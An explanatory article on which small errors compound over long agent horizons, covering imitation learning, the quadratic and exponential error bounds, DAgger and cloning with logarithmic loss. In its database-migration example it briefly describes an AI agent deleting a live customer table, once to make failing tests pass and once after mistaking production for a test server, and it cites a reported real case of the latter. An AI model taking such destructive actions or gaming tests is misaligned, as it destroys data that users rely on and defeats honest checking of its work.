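# Which small errors compound over long agent horizons and which stay bounded

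## What an agent can get wrong, and how losses grow with time

A *compounding error* is a mistake that makes later mistakes more likely or larger, so that total loss grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. A *bounded error* is a mistake whose effect stays under a fixed ceiling however long the agent runs, though the ceiling may be high. The difference matters when a machine acts many times before anyone judges the result, as when a robot copies a human demonstration or a language model works on a piece of software for days. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe a common form, which they call the compounding error problem. A learner imitates an expert's recorded behaviour with small errors, the errors add up once it acts alone, and it may end much further from the expert than its score on the recordings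 would suggest. How much the errors grow typically depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps the agent takes before anyone judges its result.

Many small errors don't compound. A misspelt log message does no more harm on the tenth day of a project than on the first. But a wrong customer number in a table that feeds other tables may do almost no harm at first and a great deal later.

### An agent, step by step

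A language model with access to a terminal might be given the job of moving a company's customer database from an old system to a new one over several days. Companies already use agents for this kind of work. In Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026), a software company reports that it had a group of AI agents write a new storage engine in one weekend, copied 24 million rows three times, and switched its live service over at 01:44, with the first error coming at 01:46.

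The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which tables have arrived, which programs still write to the old system, and how much disk space remains. An *action* is one command or one edit to a file. After each action, the state changes and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step, such as one point for every table that arrives intact. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Its *world model*, if it has one, predicts what an action will do.

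A *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given state if the agent keeps following its current policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes this estimate from the *return*, the reward the agent actually receives on a particular run. Even a good estimate can differ from the return on any one run.

Most of the theory also uses a *discount factor*, γ, a number below 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. If the agent earns one point per step forever and γ is 0.9, the discounted total is 10. In general the total is 1/(1−γ), called the *effective horizon*. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1−γ, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would last about 100 steps on average. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*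 (2026) translates the same figure into 100 trading days for a portfolio rebalanced daily. In the migration, where each step is a single command, γ = 0.99 gives a fault that surfaces 500 commands later less than one per cent of its full weight, so the agent has little reason on day one to care about what happens on day three.

The agent doesn't see the state directly, so it keeps an internal record of the state based on its observations. Murphy's example of an ambiguous observation is a picture of a door, which could belong to many different places in a building. Similarly, a terminal prompt can look much the same on a test server and on the live one.

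### Four kinds of error

Suppose that on the third day the agent deletes the live customer table. At least four different faults could have produced that command.

It might be a plain *policy error*, where the agent has the right aim and an accurate picture of the system but picks a worse action than an experienced engineer would. The engineer might, for instance, have renamed the table and deleted it a week later.

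The error might be a *world-model error*, a wrong prediction or a wrong belief about the present state. In this case, the agent's record wrongly shows the terminal connected to the test copy, where deleting the table would be harmless. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a similar case in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook the production environment for the test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of it.

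With a *value-estimate error*, the agent correctly predicts that the command will leave the company with a single, unchecked copy in the new system. But it judges that the work will then be nearly finished, though two days of repairs will remain, so it prefers deletion to the slower route.

Finally, *goal error* is a difference between what the agent tries to achieve and what it should achieve. For example, the agent might be trying to make an automated test suite pass, where the failing tests all read from the customer table. Its predictions and estimates may be excellent, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

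In all four stories the agent does damage through its actions, so an observer who only compared its commands with an expert's would record a policy error every time. Some theorems count errors this way, whatever their cause. Others assume that most of the agent is perfect and disturb one part. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) disturbs the choice of actions, the goal, the model of the environment and the discount factor, first separately and then in combination. It does not treat errors in estimating value as a separate category. Two results about "small errors" may well concern different kinds of error, so they may not conflict even when they seem to.

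### How one deviation feeds the next

The simplest account of growth fits on one line:

e(t+1) = L · e(t) + ε

The deviation after t steps is e(t), ε is the new error added at each step, and L is the factor by which the system shrinks or magnifies the existing deviation. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short derivation for world models, in which the real system and the model start in the same state and receive the same actions. After t steps, their states differ by e(t). On the next step, the model adds a new error of at most ε, and the real system would carry two states that are e(t) apart to states at most L·e(t) apart. The new gap is therefore at most L·e(t) + ε, and the line above describes the worst case, in which every step reaches this limit.

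In the migration, let e be the distance between the agent's running inventory of the database and its real contents. If the agent re-reads part of the database at each step and so removes a tenth of that distance, L is 0.9. If old mistakes remain but cause no new ones, L is 1. If the agent derives new entries from old ones, so that existing errors increase the distance by a tenth at each step, L is 1.1. With ε = 0.01 and e starting at 0, the three cases develop as follows.

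| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

The columns differ little after ten steps but greatly after a hundred, although the agent's fresh error never changed. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) gives the general solution, in which the deviation after t steps is at most ε(1 − L^t)/(1 − L) when L is not 1, and at most tε when L = 1. When L is below 1, the deviation can never exceed ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 in the first column.

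Halving ε halves every number in the table, but the benefit differs greatly between the three columns. For L = 1.1, the error previously reached at step 100 arrives only about seven steps later, or about twenty-four steps later if ε is cut to a tenth. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) makes the point that in learned simulators of physical systems, the deviation grows geometrically when L is above 1, however small ε is. In a chaotic system, such as turbulent air, the dynamics set a minimum for L that training cannot lower.

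Over a short enough run, an L just below 1 gives nearly the same deviation as L = 1. With L = 0.999 the ceiling is 10, and after 100 steps the deviation has reached 0.95, close to the 1.0 it would reach with L = 1. A bounded error can therefore do all its harm long before it gets near its ceiling.

### The shapes of growth

Papers report both the deviation at a single step and the total over all steps, so it helps to keep the two apart. In the first column of the table, the deviation levels off, but the agent still loses about 0.1 per step, so the total is 9.1 after 100 steps and 19.1 after 200. This is *linear* growth, where doubling the time roughly doubles the loss. In the middle column, the deviation itself grows linearly, and the total rises from 50.5 after 100 steps to 201 after 200. This is *quadratic* growth, where doubling the time roughly quadruples the loss, and it already counts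 as compounding. In the last column, growth is *exponential*, with the deviation multiplying by a nearly constant factor at each step.

Quadratic growth can also arise when a learner cannot recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) sketches the argument. If the learner errs with probability ε per step, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and every step from then on is lost. With ε at one in a thousand and a loss of one point per lost step, the expected loss is about 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. An agent that can lose at most one point per step cannot lose more than 200 points in 200 steps, so over a long enough run the growth must slow to roughly linear. Exponential growth must also slow wherever the loss per step has a limit. A deviation of 1,378 in the agent's inventory may do no more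 harm than a deviation of 5 if 5 was already enough to ruin the migration.

*Square-root* growth appears when errors point in random directions and partly cancel. If the agent misjudges the length of each copying job by a minute, too long as often as too short, its estimate for 100 jobs will typically be off by about ten minutes, and for 10,000 jobs by about a hundred. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, find both patterns in language models that call external tools. The total distortion of facts grows linearly with the number of calls, and individual runs deviate from that line by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of the number of calls. Their experiments on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters fit the prediction. But the proof assumes that the influence of any one response on later ones shrinks by a constant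 factor per step. This is close to assuming that L is below 1, so the result can't be used to determine whether that is true of a given agent.

How losses grow with time can depend on details that look minor. When an imitator chooses from a discrete list, such as words or chess moves, the known bounds on its loss grow at most as a power of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when an imitator sets continuous quantities, such as the force in a motor, its loss can grow exponentially, even in a system that damps disturbances when left alone.

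Success rates can fall steeply as tasks get longer even when errors don't compound. An agent that errs independently on one step in a hundred will get through 100 steps without an error a little over a third of the time, and through 200 steps about 13 per cent of the time. On a task that tolerates no errors, those are its success rates. But the expected number of errors has only gone from one to two, and no error caused another. Errors compound if a mistake at step 10, for example, changes the odds or the size of a mistake at step 11, and a decline in error-free runs is not enough to show that.

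### Total variation distance and the worst case

The recursion requires a distance between states. When outcomes are random, many theorems instead compare probabilities, usually by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any one event. For example, a copying job might succeed 90 per cent of the time, stall 8 per cent and corrupt data 2 per cent, while the agent's world model puts these at 95, 5 and 0 per cent. The largest difference for any event is five percentage points, so the distance is 0.05.

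*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lists the standard facts that make this measure convenient. One can draw an outcome from each forecast so that the two outcomes differ exactly 5 per cent of the time, so the distance acts like the chance per step that the imagined run and the real one diverge. Over independent steps the distances at most add up, so a distance of 0.001 per step comes to no more than 0.1 over 100 steps.

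A drawback of total variation is that it doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors. If the true balance of an account is certain to be 100.00 and the model is certain that it will be 100.01, the distance is 1, the maximum, just as if the model had predicted zero. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, thinks this explains much of the confusion. A standard theorem bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by the model's average one-step error in total variation. Relative to the largest total reward available, the bound grows only linearly with the effective horizon. But designers usually train their models to be numerically close, which does not by itself make the total variation small, so the theorem may not apply to their models.

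A second caution about these theorems is that a bound limits the loss in the worst case, and the usual loss may be far smaller. Theorists call a bound *tight* when some example reaches it, at least up to a constant factor. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) credits Lobel and Parr with showing this for the horizon dependence of bounds like Jiang's. No proof can improve a tight bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions, but the examples that reach it may be rare. Tětek and colleagues say explicitly that their worst-case results do not imply that every such agent will do so badly. They study the worst case to find out whether anyone can give a guarantee.

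Measured prediction errors can be far smaller than estimated amplification would allow. Bhand and Joshi estimated how much trained world models stretch the distance between pairs of states over twenty steps. For a simulated pendulum, the 95th-percentile stretch stayed above 1 in every run, which leaves room for exponential growth, but the mean squared prediction error at step twenty was only about 0.0001. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) estimated amplification factors between 8.7 and 225 per step for models of networks, of the kind that might represent agents and tools that depend on one another. Even the smallest factor, sustained for 32 steps, would multiply a deviation by about 10^30, but the median error after 32 steps was at most 0.0005 and had barely changed since step 4.

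Their runs diverged for all three random seeds on networks where a few hubs hold most of the connections, which had an estimated factor of 24. No runs diverged on the fully connected network, which had the factor of 225.

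## The view that wrong actions compound

The main argument that policy errors are the dangerous ones is that actions change the world, so an agent that acts wrongly must choose its next action in a situation its mistake helped to create. If it has never met such a situation before, it may well choose badly again. A wrong prediction or value estimate, by contrast, does no harm until it changes what the agent does. The argument comes from research on vehicles that learned to steer by imitating human drivers, and several theorems now support it.

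### Learning to steer from recordings

Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, from the late 1980s, described a three-layer neural network that took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction in which a vehicle should travel. After training on simulated road images, it could follow real roads under certain conditions. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how Pomerleau also drove the car, collected pairs of camera images and steering angles, and trained such a network to predict the angle from the image. This is *behaviour cloning*, learning to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions, with no further help from the expert.

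A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back there from the edge. A lecture by Interactive Systems Labs lists two remedies. The driver can switch learning off, steer off course, then switch learning back on to train the network on the correction, but this takes a long time and can be dangerous in traffic. The other remedy is to shift and rotate the camera images so that the car appears to be at many different angles to the road.

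Bagnell describes a learner trained without such remedies to turn screenshots of a racing game into steering angles. It fell off the track three or four times per lap. The model wasn't too simple, since a linear predictor was good enough for the task. Overfitting didn't explain the falls either, since the learner did nearly as well on new recordings as on those it had trained on. It still fell several times per lap however much data it received.

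The learner's error rate was small only on images like those in the recordings. Eventually it steered slightly differently from the human driver, and the car left the middle of the road. The next image was then unlike most of the training data, which made another error more likely, and that error took the car further from the middle. This gap between the situations in a learner's training data and those its own actions lead it into is called *covariate shift*.

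Much larger systems have had the same trouble. The Register (2018) reported on a model from the self-driving company Waymo that had learned to imitate driving from the equivalent of 30 million examples. It responded properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but it often got stuck behind parked cars or even crashed into them. It also drove poorly when the researchers disturbed its path or put it close to a collision. The researchers thought that even this much data might never have included those exact situations.

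### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage covariate shift can do. Their theorem concerns a task of T steps, each of which costs the agent between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's own runs, that is, the average chance per step that it would choose a different action from the expert there. If J stands for the expected total cost, then

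J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If each error added at most 1 to the total cost and led to no other errors, the extra cost would be at most Tε. The theorem's bound is T times as large, or T²ε.

Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, proves a bound on the learner's extra cost by asking at each step whether the learner has already made a mistake. In a slightly simplified version of the proof, ε₁ is the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at step 1 of the expert's run, ε₂ is the chance at step 2, and so on. Until its first disagreement, the learner has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still in situations that the expert visits. The chance that it has disagreed by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ. If it hasn't disagreed, its cost at step t is the same as the expert's. If it has, its cost is at most 1 higher. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at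 most that same sum.

An error at step 1 can spoil all T steps, so ε₁ appears T times in the sum over all steps, ε₂ appears T − 1 times, and so on down to the last, which appears once. The error probabilities add up to Tε, and none appears more than T times, so the sum is at most T²ε. When the chance of error is the same at every step, the sum is about half that.

The proof assumes the worst possible outcome at every step after the first error. It doesn't account for whether the learner might recover, or whether a wrong action matters at all. This makes the theorem very general, but T²ε may be far above a given learner's actual loss.

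### Three states that reach the bound

The bound is still tight, because a tiny environment reaches it. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) works through one version. The agent starts in state s₀. One action takes it to s₁, where it gets 1 point per step, and the other takes it to s₂, where it gets none. The expert always goes to s₁ and stays there, earning T − 1 points. The learner copies the expert except that it goes to s₂ with probability Tε, and then keeps choosing the action that leaves it there. The expert would choose differently in s₂, but the learner can't learn that from the recordings because the expert never visits that state.

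The learner's expected loss is Tε(T − 1). With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, it takes the wrong turn one time in ten, which averages to an error rate of one in a thousand over the 100 steps of the expert's run. The expected loss is 9.9 points, just under the bound of 10. With 1,000 steps and the same ε, the learner always takes the wrong turn and earns nothing, even though it agrees with the expert on 99.9 per cent of the recorded steps.

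The problem persists when future rewards are discounted. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a bound for discounted reward that is quadratic in the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), with a similar example. The expert takes the good branch 90 per cent of the time and the imitator 85 per cent. After that, each step earns 1 point on the good branch and loses 1 point on the bad one. The imitator averages 9.9 points less than the expert when γ = 0.99, and 99.9 points less when γ = 0.999. The loss rises about tenfold even though the measured error falls tenfold, because the training error is averaged over discounted time and the one decision that matters makes up 0.1 per cent of that time instead of 1 per cent.

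Although the three-state example proves something about error rates, it proves little about behaviour cloning, because Ross and Bagnell stipulate a policy with error rate ε instead of training one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* notes that actual behaviour cloning would make no errors in this example after a single demonstration, since it would copy the right choice in s₀ from that demonstration.

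The same paper fills the gap with a lower bound that covers every learning method. For any learner there is an environment in which its expected loss is at least of the order of ST²/N, where S is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. The environment contains states that the learner has probably never seen. It has no information there about what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. The bound holds even if the learner can query the expert during its own runs, as in DAgger. If the learner is given the effects of every action, it can reduce its loss to one that grows as T to the power 1.5.

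In these worst cases, a learner needs four times as many demonstrations to act for twice as long with the same expected loss. But these environments are chosen to be hard for the learner, and the result is no evidence that a particular road or database resembles them.

### An error with no way back

The learner in the earlier example errs with probability 0.001 at each step and loses 1 point on every step from its first error onward. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database table is in roughly this position. The table extends the example to longer runs and compares this learner with one that errs at the same rate but loses only 1 point per error.

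| Steps | Each error costs 1 point | Every step from the first error on costs 1 point | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the unrecoverable loss by 75. At 1,000 steps, about 63 per cent of runs contain an error. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the loss by only 24, because nearly every run has gone wrong by then and the loss is close to its maximum. To bring the loss over 1,000 steps back to about 5 points, the learner would have to make one error per 100,000 steps instead of one per 1,000, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate a hundred times lower.

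Errors can produce such growth without being permanent, if they last a long time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen about labelling the items in a sequence, and Sokolov derives the numbers. The correct label is the same throughout. The labeller copies its own previous answer, except that with probability ε it switches to the other label, so a second switch corrects the first. With ε = 0.001, it gets about 4.7 labels wrong in a sequence of 100 and about 284 in a sequence of 1,000. These figures are not far below those for a labeller that never recovers, because the second switch takes 1,000 steps on average.

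The total loss therefore depends heavily on how long the effects of a mistake last. Bagnell suggests reading T in the theorem as an effective horizon, which may reflect how far a single mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. If the learner in the table lost points for only 20 steps after each error, it would lose at most about 20 points over 1,000 steps instead of 368. The case for compounding is strongest in tasks where mistakes are hard to undo, but Ross and Bagnell's theorem can't be used to identify those tasks.

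### When actions are continuous

So far, the learner has either chosen the expert's action or chosen a different one. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the learner makes a tiny error at every step, for example by steering 3.02 degrees where the expert steered 3. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such errors can grow exponentially even in systems that damp every disturbance.

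They require this damping both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. In the recursion e(t+1) = L · e(t) + ε, this roughly means that L is below 1 in both cases. But L can still rise above 1 when the learner takes over.

Their main theorem describes a family of such problems in which a learner with enough demonstrations can make its error on the expert's data arbitrarily small. But for any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, the family includes a problem where the policy's error when it acts is larger by a factor of about 1.05^T after T steps, up to a constant and a ceiling. This factor is 11 after 50 steps, 131 after 100 and about 17,000 after 200. In the version where the training error falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, going from 100 steps to 200 with the same guarantee takes 131 times as many demonstrations, whereas four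 times as many were enough in the discrete worst case above.

A policy is *simple* in the paper's sense if its choice depends only on the present state, its average action changes smoothly as the state changes, and any random noise in its actions follows the same distribution in every state. A standard neural network that outputs a steering angle, with or without a fixed amount of noise, generally qualifies. The result applies to any method of learning such a policy without practising in the real system, including behaviour cloning, methods that try to infer the expert's goal, and methods that know the reward.

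A companion theorem shows that large errors occur with a probability that doesn't shrink as the horizon or the number of demonstrations grows, so a few rare runs can't account for the average error.

### Two systems behind the same recordings

The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart. The numbers below come from setting the construction's one free parameter to 0.2. The state consists of two quantities, x and y, and at each step the agent adds u to x and v to y.

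| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Both systems settle to zero if the agent does nothing. Each also settles under its own expert, which brings x to zero in one step while y shrinks to 0.6 times its previous value at each step.

A learner would have to distinguish A from B using recordings in which x starts at zero and the expert keeps it there. In both systems, y shrinks by the same factor, u equals −0.3y, and v is zero, so the recordings are identical. The learner can copy this behavior perfectly, but its policy must also specify a response to x, and it has never seen the expert respond to a nonzero x.

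Close to zero, any smooth response is nearly a straight line, so the learner in effect picks a number a and sets u = ax − 0.3y. In system A, each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a, so x settles only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2. In system B, each step multiplies x by a − 0.95, so a must be between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a meets both conditions. If the learner copies A's expert (a = −1.2), x more than doubles in size at every step in system B, and copying B's expert has the same effect in system A. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, x still grows by 7.5 per cent per step in both systems. The proof uses a more cautious 5 per cent, which matches the 1.05 in the theorem.

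Copying an expert can destabilize a system that settles by itself. In system A, x would grow by a fifth at each step if y didn't pull it back. The expert's −0.3y cancels this pull, which is harmless as long as the expert also controls x directly. The learner copies the cancellation but cannot learn the direct control.

The argument also needs something to push x away from zero, so half of the runs start in another region, where the expert uses a complicated function to land exactly on x = 0. The learner can only approximate that function, so it lands slightly to one side, and the error begins to grow. The learner could avoid this growth by letting both systems settle on their own, but then it would no longer act like the expert on the recorded values of y, which also counts as a loss in the theorem.

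Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system built this way. As an ordinary cloned policy trained, its error on held-out expert data fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. A good validation score is therefore not a reliable sign that an imitator is ready to use. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run, because the system kept damping their effects.

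But the theorem depends heavily on its conditions. If the learner knows how the system responds to actions, it can rule out every policy that would destabilize it. If the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, plain cloning avoids the exponential growth. Policies that are not simple, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid it. The construction also needs an expert who keeps x at zero. Human demonstrators usually wobble, and their wobbles may reveal which system they are in. The theorem proves that a stable system and a stable expert don't guarantee safe imitation, but it doesn't show how often real robots face such a pair of systems.

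### Systems that run away by themselves

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a separate and harsher result for systems that are stable only while the expert is in control. Here the error during execution can exceed the training error by a factor of about 2^T, again up to a constant and a ceiling. The factor doubles with every step, reaching about a million after 20 steps. The result no longer restricts the policy, which may be jagged or random and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

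The proof needs more than an unstable system. Suppose every step multiplies a single quantity x by the same factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the first step and cancel x from then on. To defeat such policies, the theorem uses systems with many dimensions, and the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the horizon. Its formula requires 43 dimensions for 100 steps and 61 for 1,000. So the result doesn't cover every unstable system, and a learner may manage quite well in one with few dimensions.

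### Why discrete choices escape

This exponential growth cannot happen to a learner that picks from a discrete list of actions and agrees with the expert often enough. When such a learner agrees with the expert, it takes the same action and ends up exactly where the expert would, leaving no small deviation for the system to magnify. Only disagreements matter. On the expert's runs there are Tε of them on average, and each can lead to errors on at most all T steps of the task, which again gives a bound of T²ε. Janson proves the theorem in essentially this way.

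The same bound holds for continuous actions, but it is useless there. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a curve of limited steepness from n exact samples. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but its chance of predicting the exact value at a new point is zero. If any deviation from the exact value counts as an error, the learner errs at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is T², which is more than the agent could possibly lose. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

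Language models choose each word or word fragment from a finite list, so the quadratic bound applies to an agent that types commands. Better training methods, such as cloning with a logarithmic loss, can weaken or remove the dependence on the horizon in some settings. But the ε in the bound is still measured on the expert's runs. If the agent's early commands have left a database in a state that no engineer would have produced, its accuracy on the engineers' recordings does not predict what it will type next.

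## The view that training and feedback keep action errors bounded

In most of the results above, the learner learns only from recordings of an expert who rarely makes mistakes. A second group of results suggests that errors often compound because of this restriction. If the learner is also taught what to do after a mistake, and can still correct it, its losses grow only in proportion to the length of the task. More recent work finds that even plain cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound.

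### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has four steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the computer records every state it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
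4. The designers add the answers to the old data and train the learner again on everything.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for several rounds, and the designers keep the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert may take some actions, because a poor learner spends much of its time in states that a better one would never visit.

After five rounds of DAgger, the kart in the previous section's racing game almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. In each round, Ross and colleagues added about 1,000 labelled images, or one lap of driving.

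Another test of DAgger used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed a player right up against one. A player trained only on those recordings often got stuck there. Under DAgger, the player also got stuck during training, but the planner then supplied the correct action. In a handwriting task, where the previous guess was only a minor part of the input for the next letter, accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

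### What one wrong action can cost

The *recoverability* of a task, μ, is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Despite the name, a large μ means recovery is hard.

To see how μ enters the loss, suppose the learner controls the first t steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. With t = 0 the expected cost is the expert's, and with t = T it is the learner's. Raising t by one changes only who acts at a single step. The learner has chosen every action before that step, and the expert will choose every action after it. If the two would act alike at that step, the cost stays the same. If they would act differently, it rises by at most μ. Adding up the T changes gives

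J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + μTε

Here ε is the learner's average error rate in the states it reaches itself, whereas in the quadratic bound ε was the error rate in the states the expert reaches.

A learner that gets back on course one step after each error has μ = 1. With one error in 1,000 steps, the bound gives losses of 0.1 points over 100 steps and 1 point over 1,000, the same as in the previous section's table.

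If one error can spoil the whole run, μ is as large as T and the bound is again T²ε, the same as for cloning, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent that has deleted the only copy of a table gains little from asking an engineer what to do next. More training may make such deletions rarer, but it doesn't reduce the damage each one does.

A cloned policy can still fail at a task where recovery is possible. Suppose the three-state example had an action that leads from the bad state s₂ back to the good state s₁. An expert who landed in s₂ would lose 1 point and return. The cloned policy's training data doesn't include s₂, so the policy may stay there and can still lose 9.9 points on average over 100 steps. With DAgger, the learner reaches s₂ in about one training run in ten, the expert shows it the action that leads back, and the average loss falls to 0.1.

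The bound requires ε to be small in all these new states. If the expert's corrections are too complicated for the learner's model to reproduce, more rounds won't help much. The number of rounds the guarantee requires also grows roughly in proportion to μT, and an expert has to be available for every round.

### Costly mistakes and human experts

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate because it would just go straight. A policy that drives off the cliff at once could therefore have very few disagreements with the expert.

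In *AggreVaTe*, the learner drives until a random moment and tries one action. The expert then takes over, and the computer records the total cost from that point on. The learner trains to choose actions with a low recorded cost. The extra loss again grows in proportion to T, but each error is now weighted by the full cost it causes later, so an irreversible error still adds a lot. The method can also fail when the learner can't match the expert's skill. If the expert drives quickly and safely along a narrow cliff road, the recorded costs will be lower there than on a longer and safer road, so the learner will be trained to take the cliff road even if every policy available to it would fall off.

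DAgger is also awkward for human experts. In driving, they have to say how they would steer while the car does something else, or share control with a program that keeps taking it away. Their answers get worse because people steer partly by feeling how the car responds. In Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues' *HG-DAgger* (2018), the human watches the learner drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and hands back control once the car is safe again. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

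Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. Each learner started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human had less control, and the researchers suspect that the human's answers had deteriorated. They warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

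### Cloning whole runs

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) question whether a learner needs this help. They study cloning with *logarithmic loss*, the usual way of training language models. The penalty at each recorded step is log(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. It is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 6.9 when p is 0.001. The penalties over a run add up to log(1/P), where P is the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Training therefore selects the policy that makes complete expert runs most likely.

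Their proof uses the probability ρ that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. Suppose the expert is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state. The learner then earns the same reward as the expert on any run without a departure, so its expected loss is at most Rρ, where R is the largest total reward available. ρ is also the same whether it is measured on the learner's runs or the expert's, because the two are identical until the first departure. A learner that rarely departs on the expert's runs will therefore rarely depart on its own, so covariate shift does not increase ρ.

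With N demonstrations, ρ is at most on the order of C/N, where C is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon doesn't appear in this bound. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the learner loses at most 1.4 per cent of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 100,000.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds ε fixed while T grows. In the three-state example, holding ε fixed meant comparing a fairly good learner with a terrible one. If the data stay fixed instead, ρ need not rise with T.

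Whether C grows with the horizon depends on how the policy is built. A single neural network uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns at step 5 also helps at step 6. A policy with a separate rule for each step has to learn each rule from scratch. Foster and colleagues give these rates for the loss with a deterministic expert:

| | Shared parameters | A separate rule for each step |
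|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | RC/N | TRC/N |
| Up to 1 point per step, so R = T | TC/N | T²C/N |

In the right-hand column, C counts only the candidate rules for a single step. The lower bound of order ST²/N from the previous section belongs in the bottom right cell. With shared parameters, doubling the task length doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same loss, rather than quadrupling it. No method can improve on this rate in general, even if it can query the expert and μ is 1. DAgger still has an advantage for policies with separate rules for each step, where it can replace R with μ.

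These guarantees assume that one candidate policy matches the expert exactly. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step, cloning that only counts disagreements can again lose on the order of T²ε. Cloning with logarithmic loss keeps its guarantee if some candidate stays close to the expert over whole runs, but this is a much stricter condition, and a model slightly too simple for the task may not meet it.

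The result is also weaker for a stochastic expert, who may choose different actions in the same state, so departing from a demonstration no longer indicates a mistake. If each step is worth up to 1 point, the loss can be of order T√(C/N), which again means that a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same loss. Foster and colleagues prove that questioning the expert doesn't remove this problem in general. But if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount, twice as many demonstrations are enough for a task twice as long. So recoverability still matters for cloning when the expert is inconsistent, as most human experts probably are.

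### Walking and shooting for longer

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure must walk right, and on the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every length. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss hardly changed with length in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which may explain the improvement. Because of the scaling, a constant loss is a constant share of the expert's reward, so the loss in unscaled points would still grow linearly with length.

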